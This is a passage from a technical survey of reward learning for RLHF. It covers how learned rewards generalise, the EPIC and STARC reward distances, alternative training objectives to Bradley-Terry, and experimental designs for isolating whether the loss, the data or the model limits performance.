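Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined learned rewards for this kind of flaw. They trained the networks to predict the true reward directly, which should be easier than learning from preferences. In one task, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The network instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules agree as long as there is exactly one goal, because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

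Michaud, Gleave and Russell confirmed this by feeding the network situations that never occur in the task. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal, the output stayed near 0 even when the agent reached the first. With many goals, the output was strongly negative.

They then used the learned reward to train new policies in a version of the task with two goals. Its outputs were now wrong nearly everywhere, but these policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still raised the score from slightly below zero to about zero. The rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head straight for it.

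The Atari results are harder to interpret. In the game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display updates one step late, so the network had to watch the ball. Michaud and colleagues removed the display and trained policies on the same learned rewards:

| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
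|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Without the display, Seaquest's learned reward became very noisy, while Breakout's hardly changed. Yet the return of Seaquest's policy fell by 24 per cent and that of Breakout's by 37 per cent, which suggests the noise wasn't decisive. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so much of the decline can't be due to the learned reward. A change in a reward model's outputs is a reason to retrain a policy and test it, but doesn't predict how well the policy will do.

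### Separating the reward from the environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn rewards that still work after such changes. Their method, AIRL, learns from expert demonstrations instead of preference pairs, but it addresses the same problem that Knox and colleagues identified in preferences based on regret, which is that the learned function can end up as the optimal advantage. If turning left leads to the goal in the training environment, that function rewards turning left, even after someone moves the wall and the left turn becomes a dead end.

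AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the policy's, while the policy learns to make its moves look like the expert's. The classifier's estimate that the expert made a move is

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than one half, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. That is the optimal advantage. The purpose of splitting f is to keep the part that depends on the environment out of the reward. The function h can absorb the value of being in each state, which depends on where actions lead, and g is left with the reward for the state itself. Developers then keep g and discard h.

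Fu and colleagues prove that this can work if the true reward depends only on the current state. The environment must also link all its states through chains in which each neighbouring pair can follow from the same earlier state. Then a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant, so it remains right however the effects of actions change. They also prove the converse that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that is right under all possible effects of actions must depend only on the state too.

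Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Ant to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59.

When Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on HalfCheetah without changing anything, restricting the reward to states lowered the score from 1,840 to 892. This may be partly because HalfCheetah's true reward penalizes large movements, which a state-only reward can't represent. For a language model, the restriction would mean scoring the state of a conversation or a computer after each step, without regard to what the model wrote or did to get there. That might suit an agent whose task is to leave a set of files in the right condition, but not a chat model, because users care about the reply itself.

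### EPIC

Retraining takes time, its results depend on the training algorithm, and it tests only the environments researchers try. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) propose comparing the learned and true rewards directly. Their distance, EPIC, removes differences that can't affect the best policy and then measures how closely the two functions agree.

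For a move from state s to s′ by action a, the first step replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A, S and S′ are random actions and states. This removes potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for every move out of s, but it lowers the average that the formula subtracts by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. For a single reply to a prompt, γ is 0 and the step simply subtracts the prompt's average score.

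The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution, a chosen mixture of moves. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the earlier example, where the true rewards are 0, 1 and 10 and the learned rewards are 0, 9 and 10, pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent, but the correlation is 0.65 and the distance is 0.42.

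Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

The size is the root-mean-square reward. K measures coverage and must be large enough that, at every step, the best policies under the learned and true rewards each make any given move at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The adjusted rewards don't depend on where actions lead, so the bound also holds in untried environments, provided K is large enough there.

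The constants make the bound very loose. In the three-response example with uniform coverage, K is 3 and the bound allows a regret of more than 100, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound guarantees a regret below 1 only if the correlation exceeds 0.9999. The actual regret of the optimal policy in this example is zero, since both rewards rank the same response first.

EPIC was a much better predictor in practice than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues used Fu and colleagues' maze, where an agent must get round a wall that moves between training and testing. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward in the training maze, using moves from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture of both. Then they trained new policies on each reward in both mazes, with nine seeds. Returns closer to zero are better.

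| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
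| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The reward learned from preferences passed the retraining test even with the wall moved. It was trained with Christiano and colleagues' method on labels generated from the true reward. Ordinary pairwise training can therefore produce a reward that transfers when the task is simple and the comparisons cover it. The two AIRL rewards failed in both mazes, although the policies trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the training maze. McKinney and colleagues later studied this pattern. These failures also conflict with Fu and colleagues' result, in which the state-only version reliably reached the goal after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues found AIRL unstable in training, so differences in implementation may explain the conflict.

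Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to mislead the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, across the wall from the agent's start, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so the distance between the two rewards is tiny when measured on data from either policy. Only the mixture of the two, which gets around the wall and then wanders, reaches the spot often enough to reveal the error.

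### STARC

Some differences between rewards still affect EPIC even though they never matter to any policy. For example, EPIC distinguishes rewards of 10 and 0 for two equally likely outcomes from rewards of 5 and 5, which have the same average. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove these differences too. One version of their adjustment replaces each reward with

average over outcomes of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

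where V(s) is the average return that some fixed policy, such as a random one, earns from state s. They then divide each adjusted reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

STARC's guarantee covers more than optimal policies. It concerns the most true reward that could be lost by switching from any policy to another with an equal or higher learned reward. In the three-response example, always writing the middle response earns a learned reward of 9 but a true reward of 1. Writing the best response 90 per cent of the time and the worst 10 per cent averages 9 on both. A developer guided by the learned reward could therefore switch from the mixture to the middle response without seeing any loss, though the true reward would fall by 8 of the 10 points available. No other switch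 to a policy with an equal or higher learned reward loses more in this example.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest such loss, as a share of the range of true returns, is at least one constant times the STARC distance and at most another. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small. EPIC has no bound of this form, because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Any other distance with both bounds must equal STARC up to constant factors.

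The drawback is that STARC depends on the environment, so a distance measured in one room may not hold in a room with a slower radiator. Researchers have to measure it again in each environment where they plan to use the reward, though they only need to be able to sample from that environment. No distance could be independent of the environment and still have STARC's lower bound, because in an environment where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return and even the worst reward model does no harm.

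Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for the version of STARC most similar to EPIC, and 0.873 for a version of STARC with a different measure of size. Distances estimated from samples in a continuous task with a robot arm were less reliable. The estimated distance between the true reward and an equivalent one was 0.90 instead of 0, and the distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the five rewards in the right order, so a developer could use such estimates to choose between reward models but not to certify one.

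### The missing true reward and the choice of coverage

Both distances compare a learned reward with the true one, which nobody has for human preferences. As Michaud and colleagues point out, people learn rewards when they can't write the true one down. The retraining test normally uses the true reward too, but without it people can still watch a retrained policy and judge what it does, which is more practical than inspecting a reward function over millions of situations.

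Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the true reward. One is to train a reference reward on a very large dataset and measure distances to that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the truth, but that last distance is unknown. The other is to compare rewards learned by different methods and trust the largest group that agree. This would catch false rewards like those in the two-room grid, which differed from one network to the next. But if all the annotators favoured long answers, the rewards in the largest group would probably score long answers higher too.

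Coverage is a problem even when the true reward is known. Suppose the harmful style makes up one in 10,000 of a language model's responses, and the true rewards of the other responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the harmful style slightly more than 1 instead of 0 but scores everything else correctly, the EPIC distance on the language model's own responses is only 0.017, which happens to match Mirage's distance under a random policy. To cover the policy that the reward model favours, K would have to be at least 10,000, which makes the bound useless.

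Broader coverage helps only if the reward model's values on the extra cases matter. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on moves far from its training data, where its values are inaccurate. This is a defect if the moves can never happen, but a transfer test should find inaccurate values on moves that may become possible in a new environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of measuring distances when researchers can sample only a few of the possible moves.

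A larger distance doesn't always mean a worse policy either. On McKinney and colleagues' 10 × 10 grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps of practice, but the retrained policies did as well as before.

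## Objectives that ask for more than a ranking

Measuring the distance between two rewards can reveal wrong spacing. To improve the spacing, a developer can train on an objective that depends on more than which response won. The regularised losses described earlier still depend only on that, and they just favour some of the functions that fit the same pairs. New objectives often come with extra labels or a different architecture, and in those cases an improvement over Bradley-Terry doesn't show that the loss was the problem.

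### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Annotators can rate each response on a fixed scale instead of comparing two. The reward model then learns to predict the rating by minimising

average of (score − rating)².

The best possible prediction is the average rating that annotators would give the response, so a score means the same thing for every prompt. With a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, for example, a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. A developer can't do this with Bradley-Terry scores, because each prompt can have its own offset.

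Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team fitted reward models to each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

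| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin term | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The weighted loss multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was.

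Regression and the best pairwise loss did about equally well from the same starting point. Ordinary Bradley-Terry was 1.5 points behind regression, and weighting by preference strength recovered 1.2 of those points, so most of the gap came from information the ordinary loss doesn't use. Using the strength labels in a margin term gave no improvement, so the way they are used also matters. All these differences are small. The standard error on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs is about half a point, and the team also used RewardBench to choose checkpoints and learning rates.

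Ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. This may be why training the regression model further on comparisons raised its accuracy from 93.0 to 93.7 per cent. Extra training on pairs derived from the ratings instead gave 92.9 per cent. The improvement, if it is real, therefore came from the new labels, not the pairwise loss.

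Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, adapting it to each of the three pairwise losses. The policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 ranged only from 40.4 to 41.1 per cent. With the ordinary loss and pairs derived from ratings, the win rate was 32.6 per cent, so the labels mattered far more than the loss. For reinforcement learning, the team used only its best reward model and an older one with a different base model, so the study doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons produce a better reward.

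### Training on both kinds of label at once

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two output layers on the same hidden state h. One produces a ranking score, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The total loss is

average of log(1 + exp(−m)) + average of (attribute scores − ratings)².

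The comparisons and ratings can come from different responses. The ratings tie the attribute scores to a fixed scale. They also change h, so they can affect the ranking score even if the developer later discards the attribute layer.

With 40,000 preference pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the ranking score's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0 per cent. But the joint model also trained on about 20,000 rated responses that the ordinary model didn't, so this comparison can't show whether the gain came from the joint loss or the extra labels.

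A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the pairwise loss, because the preference pairs were derived from the ratings and so added no information. Adding the pairwise loss to regression raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model's averaged attribute scores from 51.3 to 56.8 per cent on one dataset and from 50.0 to 56.3 per cent on another. However, regression alone had done no better than guessing, although the 70-billion-parameter model had exceeded 92 per cent after regression on one of the same datasets. Derived pairs did not improve that larger model. The pairwise loss may have compensated for a failing regression in the smaller model, which doesn't mean it would improve a working one.

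Zhang and colleagues also optimised policies, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In one test, the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, and the ratings covered only responses that appeared in the preference pairs. The true reward rose steadily with the joint model, both in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning. Averaging the scores of separately trained ranking and rating models was less effective, and in best-of-n it did worse than the ranking model alone. The joint model's ranking score worked about as well without the attribute scores as with them, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by changing h. This is evidence that a joint objective can improve a policy, but it required richer labels.

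### Ratings learned from pairs

A reward model can also produce ratings when its only labels are preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a language model a prompt and one response, and turns its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 into a distribution over ratings. For each pair, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating:

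P = sum over s of (probability that the preferred response gets s) × (probability that the other gets less than s).

Suppose the preferred response gets a 7 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3, while the other is equally likely to get a 5 or a 3. Then P, the probability that the preferred response scores higher, is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Unlike a single score, a distribution can also show that a response is divisive, with most of its probability on 2 and 8.

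Pairs alone don't determine what the ratings mean. P is 1 whether the two responses always get 9 and 8 or always get 2 and 1. The absolute level must come from what the language model has already learned about rating scales, or from further labels. The paper therefore adds optional labels of good, normal and bad for responses, which steer their ratings towards 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3 respectively. For a 32-billion-parameter model, these labels cut the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

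The gains in ranking were smaller. Replacing the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry on a model of that size lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent across the benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on role-playing conversations gives a more detailed comparison of pairwise accuracy:

| Loss | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin term | 71.0% | 75.3% |
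| Ordinal | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

The ordinal loss alone improved on ordinary Bradley-Terry by less than a point. Quality labels added about another point, and adding general data improved every method by at least three points. A margin term did about as well as the ordinal loss. But on general data, where an AI system had assigned most of the quality labels, using them lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9 per cent. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and calibration but don't train a policy.

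### Scores for unfinished responses

A conventional reward model computes a number at every token, but the loss uses only the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two penalties that make the earlier numbers predict the final score. If r(k) is the score after k tokens and r(K) is the final score, the loss for a pair becomes

Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × sum of (r(k) − r(K))² + 0.1 × sum of (r(k) − r(k+1))²,

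where the sums cover the tokens of both responses. Training treats the later score in each bracket as a fixed target, so the penalties don't pull the final score towards the earlier ones.

Predicting the average minimizes squared error, so r(k) should approach the expected final score given the first k tokens. Suppose half of the replies that open with sympathy for the panicking user go on to give useful advice and score 1.8, while the rest offer empty reassurance and score −0.2. The score after the opening should then be 0.8. This expectation depends on which policy generates the rest of the reply, so r(k) can become wrong as the policy changes.

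The method needs no new labels and doesn't change the architecture, so any difference comes from the loss. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the first halves of responses rose from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, while accuracy on complete responses hardly changed (93.5 and 93.6 per cent). The penalties add no information about what annotators want, because their target is the reward model's own final score.

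Results on other datasets were mixed. Nikulkov trained reward models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on the other two. Accuracy on complete responses rose by up to 3.7 points in four of the six cases and fell by up to 1.6 points in the remaining two.

The trained policies were about equally good. On 1,000 prompts, a Gemini model preferred the policy from the new reward model 33.7 per cent of the time and the policy from the ordinary one 34.3 per cent of the time. The main benefit was that training used less memory and time. The reinforcement learning algorithm normally trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Using the new reward model as the value model too reduced peak memory by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent. The policy in the Gemini comparison came from a variant that saved as much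 memory but no time.

Labels mattered more than the loss when Nikulkov used the scores to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 out of 100, while the best earlier method using the same data scored 43.2. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.7 when trained on general preference pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for every step scored 73.5, though its base model also specialised in mathematics.

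### Judging both items together

A reward model can also take both items at once and predict the winner. Its preferences then don't have to match the difference between two scores, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their comparisons to train the Llama model to name the better response. It reached 90.0 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 per cent for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent when they trained it to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing.

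*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to compare two videos together, but only as an additional task. The model takes an instruction and a video of a robot, and estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame. In a successful video, each frame's label is the fraction of the video that has passed. These labels give the reward a scale from 0 to 1, which comparisons alone couldn't provide. Failed attempts have no such labels, but they are still worse than successes, so another output predicts which of two videos does the task better. Further pairs come from videos of the wrong task and from successful videos that partly run backwards, so nobody has to label preferences by hand.

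Liang and colleagues added these parts one at a time, in a simulator and on a dataset of a million real and simulated videos. They measured ranking by Kendall's τ between the final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts:

| Training | Simulated tasks | Real robots in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
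| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Same objectives, network without pretraining | −0.14 | 0.01 |

In the new scenes, the comparisons without failed attempts gave about two-thirds of the improvement. In simulation, the failed attempts gave more than half of it. Neither helped a smaller network that hadn't started as a pretrained vision-language model. The comparisons made little difference to reward alignment, which is how steadily the score rises during a successful video. In the new scenes, alignment was 0.93 with progress labels alone and 0.94 with the full method.

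The reward for training robots comes from the progress output, which is computed from a single video, so the comparisons can affect it only through shared weights. The main ablations show that adding comparisons improves the ranking, but they don't show that judging both videos together is necessary, because they don't test a Bradley-Terry loss on the two videos' progress scores.

A comparison with RoboReward, another robot reward model, suggests a smaller effect. When trained on the same data, the new method had a τ of 0.55, against 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Training the new method on the larger dataset raised its τ to 0.64.

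Liang and colleagues also trained policies on the ablated reward models in two simulated tasks, with five seeds each. Policies learned fastest with the complete model, so the improvement in ranking carried over to policy training. But the complete model used both comparisons and failed attempts, so its advantage over the model with only progress labels can't be attributed to the loss.

### When Bradley-Terry distorts probabilities

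In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (November 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger problem when the fitted numbers had to be probabilities. They used a language model to predict which of 12 outcomes would follow when a robot pushed a cube, and calculated the true probabilities by simulating each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. After the model was trained on these probabilities, its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

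They then continued training on comparisons. For each one, the simulator drew an actual outcome, and a judge chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss was

−log [p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser))],

where p is the model's own probability for an outcome. With 64 comparisons per situation, the probability on outcomes that never occurred in that situation rose from 0.8 per cent to 39 per cent in one run and 43 per cent in another.

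A simpler case shows why. Suppose the cube stops short of a target half the time and beyond it the other half, but never on it. When the judge compares "short" with "on target", it picks "short" if the cube stopped short and "on target" if the cube went beyond, because "on target" is then closer to where the cube stopped. Each wins half the time. The other two comparisons are also even, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three outcomes have a probability of one third, even though the cube never stops on the target.

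The comparisons are still enough to recover the correct probabilities. "Short" beats "on target" only when the cube stops short, so its win rate of one half is the probability of stopping short. The same reasoning gives one half for "beyond", which leaves a probability of zero for "on target". Shi and colleagues built the judge's rule into a likelihood loss and trained on the same comparisons. This left at most 0.6 per cent of the probability on outcomes that never occurred. Likelihood training on the outcomes themselves, which are richer labels, left 0.4 per cent. The error therefore came from the Bradley-Terry loss, and more comparisons didn't help. The probabilities that minimise that loss, which the team calculated before training, put 37.9 per cent on the wrong outcomes.

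The model still identified the most likely outcome about as often as before. But it overestimated hazards, and with the old safety threshold it wrongly rejected about 13 per cent of pushes, up from 1.7 per cent. Choosing a new threshold removed this loss, but doing so required the true probabilities. Much of the practical loss came from four physically impossible outcomes that counted as hazards. When the team excluded them and retrained the model, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss of utility was less than one percentage point per decision.

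This experiment trained a model of the world and tested its decisions, but did not train a reward model or a policy on one. Developers don't use a reward model's scores as probabilities of responses, so a high score for a response that nobody has written isn't an error in itself. The result is more relevant to direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy's own probabilities. The method's loss matches the one in this study when β = 1 and a constant replaces the starting policy's probabilities. Shi and colleagues did not test the method with an ordinary starting policy.

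The closest parallel for reward models is the problem with Zhao, Dai and Awasthi's three strategies, where counting wins undervalued the cautious one. The same can happen when annotators disagree. If half prefer the warm reply to the panicking user, half prefer the blunt one, and everyone ranks a compromise second, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score, even if everyone likes the compromise nearly as much as their favourite. Ratings would show how much annotators like the compromise, which comparisons can't do.

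## How to tell whether the objective is the bottleneck

Several of the gains in the previous section came with extra labels, so it is hard to attribute them to the loss. It is also hard to tell whether the objective is at fault when a reward model produces a bad policy, because at least five other things can go wrong. For each possible cause, some changes should lower regret and others should make little difference.

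| Cause | Should lower regret | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or noisy labels | Correcting the labels on the same pairs | A larger reward model |
| Poor coverage | Adding pairs of responses from the trained policy | Adding pairs from the old sources |
| Too little data | Adding pairs from the old sources | A larger reward model |
| Reward model too small | A larger reward model on the same pairs | Adding pairs of any kind |
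| Flawed policy training | Different training settings with the same reward model | Any improvement to the reward model |
| The objective | A different loss on the same pairs | Any number of correct, relevant pairs with the old loss |

More data helps with random label errors but not with systematic ones. If annotators flip a quarter of the labels at random, the errors tend to cancel out as pairs are added. But when annotators consistently prefer longer answers, extra pairs only strengthen the reward model's bias toward them.

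*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats coverage as a factor that amplifies the reward model's errors and grows as the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data. For example, if a policy writes one kind of answer 50 times as often as it appears in the training data, an error on that kind of answer counts 50 times as much in the policy's average reward as in the training error. Adding pairs from the policy to the training data reduces this factor without changing the loss.

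The simplest check on policy training is to train a policy on the true reward with the same settings. If that policy also has high regret, the reward model isn't the main problem. Slow progress with a learned reward is harder to interpret, because Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance slows training even when the ranking is perfect. The experimenter should therefore also train for longer and try best-of-n, which involves no policy training.

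### Adding data until it stops helping

The most decisive test needs a known true reward, so that labels cost almost nothing and regret is measurable. It goes as follows:

1. Train a reward model with the standard loss, train a policy on it and measure the policy's regret.
2. Do the same with an alternative loss on the same pairs.
3. Sample responses from both policies, label new pairs with the true reward and add them all to the shared dataset.
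4. Repeat with, say, four times as many pairs each round.

The new pairs have to come from both policies, because each loss may lead its policy to different responses. If they came only from the standard loss's policy, the alternative loss could do badly just because the data didn't cover its policy's outputs.

If, for example, regret under the standard loss falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 over four rounds, data was the limit. If it instead stays at about 0.28 from the second round onwards, while regret under the other loss reaches 0.10 on the same pairs, the objective was the limit. If regret stays at 0.28 under both losses, something else is the limit, perhaps a reward model that is too small or comparisons that lack information no loss can supply.

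A plot of gain against the number of comparison pairs can look flat long before the gain stops growing. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, going from 150,000 to 300,000 pairs raises the best achievable gain by only about 3 per cent. This upper limit applies to every loss, because the proof allows for policies that use the comparisons directly, without a reward model. A nearly flat curve under the standard loss is therefore weak evidence against that loss unless another loss does better.

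Their experiment is close to the first half of the test. One language model wrote both the training and the test responses, and they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs. They also reweighted sampled responses as a KL penalty would, and the peak reward grew with the data much as it did in best-of-n. But they used only the standard loss, so the experiment can't show whether another loss would have needed less data.

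How the experimenter generates labels can also determine the result in advance. If the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise and the reward model can represent the true reward, Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that, given enough data, the objective can't limit the reward model on the pairs that the data cover. The objective might still use data inefficiently.

Error-free labels determine how responses rank but not how far apart their rewards are, so a policy trained with a KL penalty may keep some regret however many pairs there are. A different loss can't recover those distances from the same labels unless its built-in assumptions happen to be right.

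The test can point to the objective as the bottleneck only if the labels violate the Bradley-Terry assumption in a way that another loss can handle. The clearest published example is Shi and colleagues' pushed-cube experiment, in which a loss built on the judge's rule succeeded on the same comparisons, but the experiment involved no reward model or policy.

### Crossing two losses with two datasets

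A full series of datasets is expensive. A smaller design trains four sets of reward models, one for each combination of two losses and two datasets, and then trains policies on all of them. These regrets are invented for illustration:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| New loss | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The new data lowers regret by 0.25 with the standard loss and by 0.23 with the new loss. Changing the loss lowers regret by only 0.05 on the old data and 0.03 on the new data, so data was the main limit here. An experimenter who tried only the new loss on the old data could correctly report a 12.5 per cent reduction in regret and still miss most of the available improvement.

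A second invented table would suggest that the objective was the problem:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| New loss | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With the standard loss, the new data now reduces regret by only 0.04. Switching to the new loss removes more than half of the regret on either dataset, and the new data then reduces regret by 0.10, as one would expect if the standard loss were not using some of the information in the data. The table doesn't prove that regret with the standard loss has levelled off at 0.36, and showing that would take further rounds of data.

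The objective and the data may also both be bottlenecks. If the new loss alone gave 0.38, the new data alone 0.37 and the two together 0.10, someone who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Detecting small differences takes many runs. If regret varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each cell averages five runs, the standard error of a difference between two cells is about 0.025. In the first table, the effect of the data is nine or ten standard errors, but the effect of the loss on the new data is slightly more than one. Halving the standard error would take 20 runs per cell.

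### Making the comparison fair

All four cells should start from the same base model, because the choice of base can matter more than the loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with the same loss and the same 26 million pairs. The one based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.3 for the one based on Qwen3.

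Each loss also needs the same amount of tuning rather than the same settings, because a learning rate that suits the standard loss may be wrong for another. The fairest approach is to give each loss the same number of tuning trials and choose among those trials using validation data, without looking at the final regret measurements.

Policies should be compared at the same KL distance from their starting point. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving the strength of the KL penalty, so a loss that produces wider margins will move its policy further under the same penalty. A difference in regret might then reflect how far the policies moved rather than the quality of the rewards. The runs should also use several random seeds for both the reward model and the policy.

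If two losses produce reward models with equal held-out accuracy but different regrets, the difference must come from something that held-out accuracy doesn't measure, such as the spacing between reward scores or mistakes on rare responses. But a loss may reduce regret by raising accuracy, and comparing only models matched on accuracy would hide that benefit. An experimenter should therefore compare the best reward model from each loss first, and the matched ones afterwards.

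In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) come close to meeting these standards for the reward models themselves. They tested every combination of five objectives, including NormBT and sum-to-zero regularisation, and four ways of labelling the same 99,926 pairs. One way used hard labels. The other three softened the labels to the same average, about 0.96, but distributed the softening differently across pairs. They trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 60 reward models, all on one base model.

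Softening the labels changed accuracy by less than one percentage point under every objective, but it narrowed the margins between scores. Margins were 89 to 93 per cent as wide as with hard labels when each soft label stayed with its intended pair, and 82 to 86 per cent as wide when the experimenters shuffled the same soft labels among pairs from the same source.

The direction of some effects depended on the loss, which a study with only one loss could not have shown. Compared with pair-specific labels, giving every pair from a source the same soft label made scores less sensitive to superficial edits, such as added length or flattery, under Bradley-Terry but more sensitive under NormBT. But Lin and colleagues used one learning rate for all five objectives, which may have suited some better than others, and they didn't train any policies.

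### Better data with the standard loss

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the strongest evidence that better data can improve reward models without a new objective. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, curated 26 million of them and trained every reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The first stage of curation ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People checked a small set of labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify factual claims and running code to test it. A reward model then trained on labels from language models, and its errors on the human-checked pairs determined which pairs to label next. The system retrieved eight similar pairs for each one the reward model got wrong, and four for one it got right with only 60 per cent confidence. Language models labelled these new pairs after seeing similar examples that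 people had judged.

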